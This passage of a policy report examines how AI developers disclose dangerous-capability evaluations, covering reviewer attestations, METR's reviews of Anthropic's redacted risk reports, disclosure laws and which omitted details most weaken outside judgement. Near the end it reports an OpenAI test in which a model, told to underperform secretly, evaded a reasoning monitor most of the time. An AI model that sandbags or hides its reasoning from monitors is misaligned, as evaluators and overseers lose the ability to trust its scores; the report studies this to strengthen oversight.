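> Two of our staff spent 90 hours over three weeks reviewing the elicitation for this test. We read the full log, all the prompts and a description of the fine-tuning data, but not the data itself. We also had access to the model without safeguards. The published gains match the log, and we know which change produced each one. Before starting, we agreed to look for untried methods, faults in the software and signs that the score was still rising. We found no faults. We reran 20 tasks with a different scaffold, and the model solved six, the same number as in the developer's run. One of us thinks the developer should have tried a larger token limit. The developer disagrees and has not tested this. The developer could remove confidential information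 from this statement but could not change our conclusions. It removed the name of one tool, and this does not affect our conclusions. We received free access to the model and no payment.

This takes under 200 words and reveals nothing an attacker could use. The admission about the token limit is probably the most useful part, because it shows where the inability claim is weakest. The rerun is weaker evidence than it sounds, since 20 tasks are too few to detect a modest improvement.

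In the earlier example, a reader should be 90% confident that a low-scoring model lacks the skill after thorough elicitation, and 61% confident after a single plain prompt. A reader who considers both kinds of elicitation equally likely should be about 73% confident. If a reviewer would approve thorough elicitation 90% of the time and poor elicitation 20% of the time, its approval makes it 82% likely that the elicitation was thorough (0.90 / 1.10) and raises the reader's confidence to about 83%. Approval from a reviewer who approves everything leaves it at 73%. Readers can't tell from the weak statement which of these reviewers gave the approval.

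### SecureBio and the AEF-1 standard

SecureBio, which designed the Virology Capabilities Test, has published the rules it follows when it assesses models before release. The rules build on AEF-1, a standard SecureBio helped write as a member of the AI Evaluator Forum. SecureBio says the standard covers access and resources, conflicts of interest, control over the analysis, transparent methods and the protection of sensitive information.

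SecureBio asks developers for versions of the model without safety filters or safety training. In its public reports, it states which versions it received, how long it had them, and whether the access was too limited to judge the model properly. It also discloses any funding, which can never depend on the results.

Developers see SecureBio's reports in advance and can point out confidential business information for redaction, but they have no authority to hide a model's performance or an unfavourable finding. SecureBio itself withholds hazardous biological information. Whenever it redacts something, it states whether the redactions materially affect its conclusions. Every attestation should include such a statement, since it doesn't compromise safety.

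SecureBio released a public report on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 independently of the company, and plans to keep publishing such reports "when necessary and helpful". That wording leaves SecureBio free to publish nothing, so readers can't infer much from the absence of a report.

SecureBio does not share the solutions to its private tests with the developers whose models it tests, and it gives them only summary scores so that they cannot train for particular tasks. It can therefore confirm a score better than the developer can. But SecureBio isn't independent of the test itself, so a third organisation would have to check whether the questions and answers are sound.

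### METR's comments on Anthropic's redactions

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports contain the most detailed public comments on redacted passages. The risk reports mostly concern sabotage, Anthropic's term for a model taking harmful actions on its own, rather than the risk of a model helping with biological weapons. The same review method would work just as well for a biology test.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) compared the full report with the public version. It assessed the scope of the redactions, the reasons given for them, the balance between Anthropic's interests and the public's, and whether any redaction was material to METR's disagreements with the report. METR found that the redactions were relatively small and that Anthropic had marked each one in place, so readers could be fairly sure that nothing else was missing.

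METR accepted Anthropic's stated reasons for the redactions, which were misuse and commercial sensitivity. It identified only two redactions that mattered to its assessment. One covered estimates of how much more computation had gone into Claude Opus 4 than into an earlier model, and the other covered details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic added a public summary of this information. METR disclosed that it could not directly verify the estimates, so readers know that the conclusion is supported by undisclosed figures for which they have only Anthropic's word.

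The review also led Anthropic to revise parts of the report. Anthropic initially told METR that it had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning during training. Such pressure could teach a model to hide its intentions. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again and found that the pressure might not have been negligible.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), on Claude Opus 4.6, assessed five redactions. Anthropic had labelled four as protecting intellectual property and one as protecting public safety. METR considered the first four labels appropriate, although one of those passages was commercially sensitive rather than intellectual property. It would have added "operational security" to the fifth label. METR thought that publishing the passages would do Anthropic some harm and teach the public little about the risk, although some information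 from one passage could have been released with little harm.

A reviewer who checks only marked redactions will miss evidence that the developer never put in the report. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found no redactions to comment on, but the section it reviewed relied substantially on non-public evidence. METR did not assess whether Anthropic should have left that evidence out.

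One section of Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6 relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees and stated that none of them believed the model met the threshold for replacing an entry-level researcher. Anthropic told METR privately that one of the 16 had never directly answered the question. METR called the published sentence inaccurate and expected Anthropic to correct it. METR agreed the risk was very low, but only because of evidence from outside the report.

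METR's publication list includes two further reviews of Anthropic's August risk report, from October and November 2026. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR found a difference between the public and private versions. In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two, thought this more likely too high than too low, and called it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public sentence was close to Anthropic's best estimate but left out the uncertainty, and only someone with both versions could have noticed the omission.

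### When the developer redacts the reviewer

On 5 November 2026, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR disclosed that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

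| What METR examined | Dates of the work | Anthropic's control over METR's text | Changes to METR's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 sabotage report | 20 August to 28 October 2025 | Review for confidential information | None |
| Opus 4.6 sabotage report | 11 February to 4 March 2026 | Redaction, and a veto on publication | One minor point reworded |
| Automated R&D section of the February 2026 report | 6 March to 27 April 2026 | Redaction, and a veto on publication | None |
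| Pace of AI development at Anthropic | 12 August to 29 October 2026 | Redaction of non-public information | Most of the key evidence removed |

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR admitted the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than would be ideal. METR's best guess was that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, but the true figure could be between 1.3 and 3 times. Without most of the evidence, outsiders can't judge whether that range is too wide or too narrow.

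Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. Both the commercial reason and the safety reason may be true, but they justify hiding the same passages, so readers can't tell which one motivated the redactions. A reviewer could state which reason it accepts for each redaction, as METR did for Opus 4.6.

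A veto over publication is a more serious problem than redaction because readers would see only the reviews that a developer was willing to release. Anthropic reduced this problem during both 2026 reviews in the table by letting METR say publicly that it was reviewing the report, so people could have asked why if a review had never appeared. METR wants future agreements to let developers request redactions but not block publication.

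Other arrangements give developers less power. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies decided what non-public evidence METR could disclose. But they had no editorial control, according to a METR thread reposted in Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. METR stated that the report contained no redactions important to its conclusions, except where noted.

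Even an informal list of what was removed can help. In an online comment on an earlier METR report, Lucas Sato, who works at METR, said the redactions included longer extracts from a model's reasoning and details of a questionnaire, and that none of the redactions had affected the report's conclusions or tone. He also thought it reasonable for a company to review a report that was not meant as formal oversight. That defence is weaker for an attestation under STREAM, because the attestation replaces evidence that readers would otherwise see.

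### What the law requires

Developers can sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code's safety and security chapter requires signatories to give the AI Office an unredacted model report unless national security laws require redactions. Signatories must explain in the report how they ran and scored the relevant evaluations, how they elicited the model's capabilities, and how the scores compare with human baselines where these exist. They must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.

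The public receives much less. Signatories publish a summary only if, and as far as, this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The summary needs only high-level descriptions of the results and safeguards, and developers may remove anything that would undermine safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The AI Office would be well placed to attest that a summary is faithful, but the Code does not require this.

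California's SB 53 lets developers redact published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the character and justification of the redactions in the published document, as far as the reasons for redacting permit, and keep the unredacted information for five years. The law doesn't require an independent party to check that description. Large developers must also report the extent to which they involved third-party evaluators, but they don't have to involve any.

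The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 let developers make "appropriate redactions" to their published safety protocols for reasons such as public safety, trade secrets and privacy. On request, the state's attorney general could see a version with only the redactions that federal law required. The state later agreed to amendments that brought the Act closer to California's law, so the June 2025 wording is not a reliable guide to developers' current duties.

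### How far to trust the reviewer

Reviewers depend on developers for access, and a developer that dislikes a review can invite someone else next time. *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*, a newsletter article on a paper by Brundage and colleagues, notes that independent auditors typically have access only to public interfaces. METR has unusual access to internal documents and staff, and an obvious reason to want to keep it. Its public criticism of the employee survey is some evidence that this incentive has not silenced it. A Frontier Model Forum (2025) report says that outside assessments can help confirm safety claims "in appropriate contexts", which would let developers decide when to have one. A legal right of access would reduce reviewers' dependence on developers better than any promise from the reviewer.

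Reviewers' dependence on developers for payment is easier to fix. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR relies on donations and accepts no payment for its work, though companies give it access and free use of their models. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that developers pay into a common fund, so that no reviewer depends on the company it is reviewing. The article suggests the Frontier Model Forum provide the initial funding. Reviewers would still depend on the industry as a whole unless someone outside it chose who received the grants.

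Conflicts of interest also exist outside individual contracts. Staff at METR and SecureBio helped write STREAM, which creates demand for the kind of statement both organisations could provide. This doesn't make the rule bad, but it is a reason to want other reviewers too.

Short deadlines limit what a reviewer can find. In the summer 2025 review, METR wanted to interview employees to check Anthropic's written answers, but had spoken to only one by the time it published. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies, but a single interview is weak evidence. Checking a log against raw answers is much quicker than testing a model from scratch, so a few weeks may be enough for a narrow attestation. The reviewer should report how much time it had and limit its conclusions accordingly.

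Finally, one reviewer may miss what many readers would catch. If 20 outsiders each had a 10% chance of noticing a flaw, the chance that at least one would notice it is about 88%, compared with 60% for a single specialist who had a 60% chance. But outsiders can't find a flaw in a log they can't read, so without a specialist, hazardous details would often go unreviewed. Adding a second, equally skilled specialist would raise the chance to 84% if the two had different blind spots, which is a good reason to choose reviewers from different organisations and publish their disagreements. Developers should also let outsiders review everything that is safe to release.

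## Which omissions most weaken an outsider's judgement

Developers also leave out many details that they could publish safely, with no need for an independent reviewer. In October 2025, Reed and colleagues checked three model reports against STREAM to measure how much the developers had omitted. The reports covered OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and came out between April and June that year. For most of the tests, two of the three researchers separately judged whether the developer had met each criterion fully, partly or not at all. All three then discussed the disagreements, settled a few by majority vote, and sent the results to the companies for comment.

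The overall count covers 23 criteria. For each criterion, Reed and colleagues took the best treatment they could find for any test in any of the three reports:

| Best treatment in any report | Number of criteria |
|---|---|
| Fully met | 8 |
| Partly met | 8 |
| Not met | 7 |

No single test came close to this combined standard. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to ProtocolQA, but only 8 of 22 for its long-form questions on biological risk. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19. The developers could therefore have improved a lot by copying one another. It's hard to argue that a kind of detail is too dangerous to publish when a competitor has already published it for a similar test.

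The seven unmet criteria include a sample question, full details of elicitation, and the conditions that would have overturned the conclusion. Anthropic published a threshold for each test, but Reed and colleagues wanted developers to explain how results from several tests would combine into a higher or lower risk level. They don't ask for a binding formula, so a developer could publish examples of worrying results in advance and revise them later.

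Three reports from one spring are a small sample, and Reed and colleagues warn that they may not represent the industry or even the three companies. The comparison covers only chemical and biological benchmarks, and other people could reasonably score some criteria differently. The researchers had also helped write STREAM, so they judged the reports by their own view of what matters, and the companies wrote the reports before STREAM existed.

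The three reports were also among the most detailed available. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology, compared what eight developers had disclosed. Meta mentioned testing whether Llama 4 could help with chemical and biological attacks, but gave no details of scope or method. The institute's table lists no such tests for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba.

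### Missing settings in a database of test results

*Evaluation Cards* (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined far more results in much less depth. It merged public records into a database of 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results. The database covers public benchmarks of every kind, not just tests of dangerous capabilities.

About 96.5% of the results lacked at least one basic setting needed to rerun the test. The settings most often missing were the limit on output length and the temperature, which controls how random the output is. For tests of AI agents, no record included the evaluation plan or the limits on the run. In 180 cases in the database, both the developer and an outsider reported a score for the same model on the same benchmark. On average, the outsiders supplied 16.6% of the basic settings and the developers supplied none.

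These percentages probably exaggerate how much developers leave out. Much of the database comes from leaderboards and automatic conversion, so a setting that a developer mentioned only in the text of a PDF may count as missing. Records for the typical benchmark filled only 10.7% of the 28 fields that Ghosh and colleagues looked for, but the researchers had invented one of the empty fields themselves, so nobody had yet had much chance to fill it in.

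In 94 of the 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same measure for the same model, the scores differed by more than 5%, which Ghosh and colleagues used as a warning level. That level ignores sampling error, so some of the gaps may be due to chance. Others probably come from differences in set-up, but a reader can't tell which gaps these are when the settings are missing. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a score, so there was nothing to compare it with.

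### How to compare omissions

Neither count shows which omissions matter most. STREAM gives each criterion at most one point, so a developer loses as much for omitting a forecast as for not saying whether the safeguards were on. The comparison below, the reading of three 2026 releases and the final ranking are this report's own judgements.

An omission is more serious if the missing detail could greatly change the score. Leaving out 40 refusals can completely change what a score means, which is rarely true of leaving out the graders' job titles.

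An omission is less serious if readers can use other published facts to limit how much it could matter. If a developer states that a model got 38 of 60 questions right and refused 16, readers know it would have scored between 63% and 90% if it had answered everything, but they have no published number that sets a similar limit on what better elicitation could have achieved.

Outsiders also need to know whether a score is likely to be too low or too high. Refusals, weak scaffolding and strict graders make a model look less capable, while lenient graders and leaked answers make it look more capable. A reader who knows the direction of the error can at least treat the score as a lower or upper bound.

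How dangerous a detail is to publish doesn't affect how much readers lose when it is left out. The developer should publish important details that are harmless and seek an attestation for those that are dangerous.

### Details that an inability claim depends on

A claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability is wrong if the model is more capable than its score suggests, so the most damaging details to omit are those that could reveal a falsely low score. These are mainly how the evaluators elicited the model's capabilities, which safeguards were active during testing, and how many attempts the model had at each task.

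A recent example shows how much refusals can matter. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company describes four tests of whether the model could help novices create known biological threats. It sets a level of concern for each, based on experts' scores, and gives the model's score both as measured and with every refusal counted as a success:

| Test | Questions | Level of concern | Score as measured | Refusals counted as successes |
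|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 60 | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 156 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Whether the model scores above the level of concern on the tacit knowledge test depends on how refusals are counted. The two scores are consistent with 38 right answers, 16 refusals and 6 wrong answers. Leaving out the refused questions, as SecureBio does in its own tests of the model, would give 38 out of 44, or 86%, which is also above 80%. If OpenAI had published only the 63.3%, readers would have thought the model was well below the experts.

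A model that refuses more often gets a higher adjusted score, which can mislead people comparing models. OpenAI attributes some large jumps in its reported scores mostly to safety training that made Astra refuse more, rather than to greater skill. Readers therefore need both the adjusted and unadjusted scores.

OpenAI concluded that Astra stayed below its higher biology threshold, called Critical, after four other tests. It tested a version it calls "helpful-only" so that refusals would not hide the model's abilities, which is good practice. It also explains how it chose the level of concern for each test, but it gives much less detail about elicitation. It says it tried "a variety of elicitation methods, including scaffolding and prompting where relevant", and names the tools for some of the tests. In its descriptions of the four tests, OpenAI doesn't report how many changes the testers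 made or whether the scores were still rising when they stopped. Nor does it explain there what it would have concluded if the model had crossed the level of concern on only one of them.

Meta was more specific about elicitation in its May 2026 report on Code World Model. For the hacking tests, Meta states that the model had ten attempts at each challenge, with 15 minutes per attempt, and that successful attempts usually finished well before the limit. The report also gives the scaffold, the two tools, and the system prompt and settings for each model. These details don't give an attacker any real help, but they let readers object that a better scaffold might have raised the scores, a possibility Meta accepts.

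Meta also discloses that it did not retrain the model to see how dangerous someone could make it, because it assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. Anyone can download and retrain this model, so the inability claim doesn't cover users who have that expertise. If Meta had not disclosed this gap in its testing, readers might have assumed that the claim covered everyone.

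The human baselines reveal something else about Meta's claim. On three of SecureBio's biology tests, Code World Model scored about the same as experts:

| Test | Experts | Code World Model |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology | 33.0% | 32.7% |
| Human pathogens | 31.0% | 31.2% |
| Virology | 22.0% | 23.8% |

Meta therefore can't argue that the model is clearly worse than experts on these tests. It argues that releasing the model adds little risk, since three models that people could already download did as well or better. This argument may be right, but it depends on whether those models are an acceptable standard. Readers who saw only the comparison between models would not know that all of them matched or outperformed the experts.

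One result from OpenAI should make readers more cautious about low scores in general. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, the model's accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. OpenAI then told it to avoid detection as well, and used another AI system to check its written reasoning for signs that it was underperforming on purpose. This monitor caught fewer than 11% of the questions that Astra had deliberately got wrong, compared with nearly 100% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if the model tried to underperform secretly.

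Astra was following instructions in this test, so the result doesn't mean that it held back in the real ones. OpenAI's other tests also suggest that it is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety rules. But a reader who didn't know about the result would put too much trust in a low score.

Readers can recognise some low scores as suspicious if the developer describes the test. In a protein test that OpenAI is now retiring, the model had to pick the one right candidate from five but was not told that only one was right. Astra scored 0.0%. If the score is the share of tasks that the model got exactly right, picking one candidate at random would have given about 20%. A score that far below chance probably reflects the model's answering strategy rather than its ability. A reader who saw only "0.0%, below our 30% threshold" would probably have found it reassuring.

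### Details that a claim of capability depends on

A claim that a model has a dangerous capability is wrong if the score is too high or if the test doesn't measure the danger. Weak elicitation is no reason to doubt such a claim, since a model that succeeds with a poor set-up would probably do at least as well with a better one. Readers mainly need to know whether the tasks are relevant, whether the grading was too lenient, and who was in the human comparison group.

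According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The system card's evidence includes a perfect score on ExploitBench, which is based on 41 known flaws in the software that runs code on web pages. On its own, this score is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model's training data could have included descriptions of old flaws. OpenAI describes a task in which Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then succeeded by recalling a different one.

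To deal with this, OpenAI built a second test from flaws that became public after the model's training data ended. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had previously reported. The dates of the flaws are therefore some of the most useful facts in the cybersecurity section, because they let readers tell skill from memory. Publishing them as a range is harmless.

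Grading also matters. On a different test of finding software flaws, OpenAI discovered that the public grading program could not accurately determine whether the model had found the intended flaw, so OpenAI added an AI agent to check.

Some claims of capability are only precautions. OpenAI treats Astra as "High" in biology because it exceeded the level of concern on three of the four tests in the table, but adds that laboratory studies might change this conclusion. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 treats the model as able to help make known chemical and biological weapons, but not new ones. If the precaution is unnecessary, the main harm is stricter safeguards than the model needs. Readers can therefore accept such a claim on less evidence than a claim that a model lacks a capability.

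Anthropic's conclusion about new weapons is that Opus 5.5 lacks a capability, and a claim of that kind needs more support. Anthropic argues that the model differs only modestly from an earlier one, Claude Mythos 5.1, and has not improved on several weaknesses that ruled out the capability in that model. To judge this argument, an outsider would need to know what those weaknesses were and how hard the testers tried to get round them.

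In the same system card, Anthropic claims that Opus 5.5 is far from able to replace its researchers, and adds that external testing was consistent with its conclusions. METR (2026), which did some of this testing, had access to the model for ten working days and tested its capabilities on five tasks. It calls its evaluation preliminary and says it was not trying to verify whether the model met any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies. "Consistent" is a fair description, but a reader who didn't know the scope of METR's work could easily think the testing had confirmed Anthropic's conclusions.

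### Whether inability claims need more openness

Some experts in the Frontier Model Forum's discussions want more openness about inability claims. They argue that outsiders need the detail to review these claims, and that a test is less dangerous to describe if it found no dangerous capability. Another reason for openness is that a mistaken inability claim may lead a developer to release a dangerous model with too few safeguards.

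The Forum doesn't set out the case against this view, but its other concerns suggest one. The argument about lower danger is partly circular, because it assumes the claim is true. If the testers missed a capability, publishing their full set-up would give attackers a head start on a model with few safeguards. Some material, such as a full threat model or an answer key, is equally hazardous whatever the model scores.

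If reports gave less detail when a model scored high, a short description would become a sign of danger. Naming the sub-domain only when the score is low leaks information in the same way.

These objections are good reasons to withhold tasks and unusual techniques. They are much weaker reasons to withhold the number of refusals, the number of attempts or the gain from each round of elicitation, since these numbers won't help an attacker even if the inability claim is wrong. Developers could avoid the leak by publishing these numbers whatever the result, and outsiders would still get most of what they need to review an inability claim.

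### Removing details from the spinach test

In the spinach example, the model scored 30% on 100 tasks, and the developer claims that it lacks the skill because this score is below the 50% level of concern. For each detail, the table gives a possibility that readers could no longer rule out if that detail alone were omitted, using the calculations from earlier sections.

| Detail removed | What could be true |
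|---|---|
| None | The 95% interval is about 21% to 39% |
| How the score changed during elicitation | It was still rising, and there is no way to calculate how far it would have gone |
| Number of attempts | With five attempts, the model would solve 83% of the tasks at least once |
| Grader's error rates | The true score is anywhere from 13% to 56% |
| Refusals | The model solved 50% of the tasks it attempted |
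| Number of tasks | There were only ten, so the interval is about 2% to 58% |
| Date of the level of concern | The developer chose 50% after seeing the score |
| Conditions of the human baseline | The experts would have scored 80% with a full day and their books |
| Number of answers dropped after disputes | The score is between 28% and 35% |

These are only possibilities, and most developers don't test a model on ten tasks and hide the fact. But the model could be at or above the level of concern if a report omits any one of five details: the elicitation record, the attempts, the error rates, the refusals or the number of tasks. The dropped answers make little difference, and omitting the baseline conditions mainly hides how weakly the 50% level is justified.

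Omitting two details together can do more damage than the sum of their separate effects. Suppose a model refuses 40 of 100 tasks and answers the other 60 correctly, but the autograder passes only half of the correct answers. The published score would be 30%. Accounting for refusals alone would raise it to 50% of attempted tasks, and accounting for grading errors alone would raise it to 60% of all tasks. Readers who know neither the refusals nor the grader's error rates can't rule out that the model got every task it attempted right.

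Publishing either the number of refusals or the grader's accuracy would help a lot. If readers knew the model had refused nothing, the same grading errors would put the true score at 56% rather than 100%. If they knew the grader was accurate, they could rule out a score above 50% on the attempted tasks, provided there were no more than 40 refusals.

The effect is different when a developer claims that the capability is present. Suppose a later model scores 55% and the developer says it is better than the experts, who scored 50%. If the grader passes 95% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, the model's true score is (0.55 − 0.20) / (0.95 − 0.20), or about 47%, which is below the experts' score. If the experts took a one-minute, closed-book test, they could score 80% in normal conditions. If the report omits both the grader's error rates and the experts' test conditions, a model described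 as better than the experts could be 33 percentage points behind them, assuming that people marked the experts' answers accurately.

An outsider also needs to know where the tasks came from. If the answers to 20 of the 100 tasks were on the internet, and the model remembered all of them, it solved only 35 of the other 80, or 44%. A developer that left out the tasks' source would hide that the model did worse than the experts on new problems.

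### A ranking of details

The table ranks each detail by how much its omission weakens an outsider's judgement if the developer publishes everything else. It gives more weight to inability claims because a mistaken one could leave a dangerous model without adequate safeguards. Someone who worried more about false alarms would rank the human baseline and the task categories higher. "Yes" in the last column marks a detail that is damaging to omit and safe to publish in almost any field.

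Omitting the record of elicitation weakens an outsider's judgement most, because readers can't work out the effect of elicitation from anything else. It is also one of the details that Reed and colleagues found nobody had fully described. Omitting the name of an unusual technique matters much less, as long as readers know how much the technique raised the score.

| Rank | Detail | Damage to an inability claim | Damage to a claim that the capability is present | Hazard of publishing | Damaging to omit and safe to publish |
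|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rounds of elicitation, types of change and size of gains | Very high | Low | Low, if the developer lists the gains and changes separately | **Yes** |
| 2 | Active safeguards and number of refusals | Very high | Low | Very low | **Yes** |
| 3 | Grader's error rates | High | High | Very low | **Yes** |
| 4 | Attempts per task, budget and stopping rule | High | Medium | Very low | **Yes** |
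| 5 | Level of concern, when the developer set it, and what would have changed the conclusion | High | Medium | Low | **Yes** |
| 6 | Number of tasks and answer format | High | Medium | Very low | **Yes** |
| 7 | Who took the human baseline test, and under what conditions | Medium | Very high | Very low | **Yes** |
| 8 | Number of tasks in each broad category, and whether the answers were public | Medium | High | Low, after a check for revealing combinations | **Yes** |
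| 9 | Full tasks and answer key | Medium | High | High | No: seek an attestation |
| 10 | Name of an unusual technique that sharply raised the score | Medium | Low | High | No: seek an attestation |
| 11 | Exact cost per success | Low | Low | Medium | No |
| 12 | Names of experts and graders | Low | Low | Medium, mainly to the people named | No |
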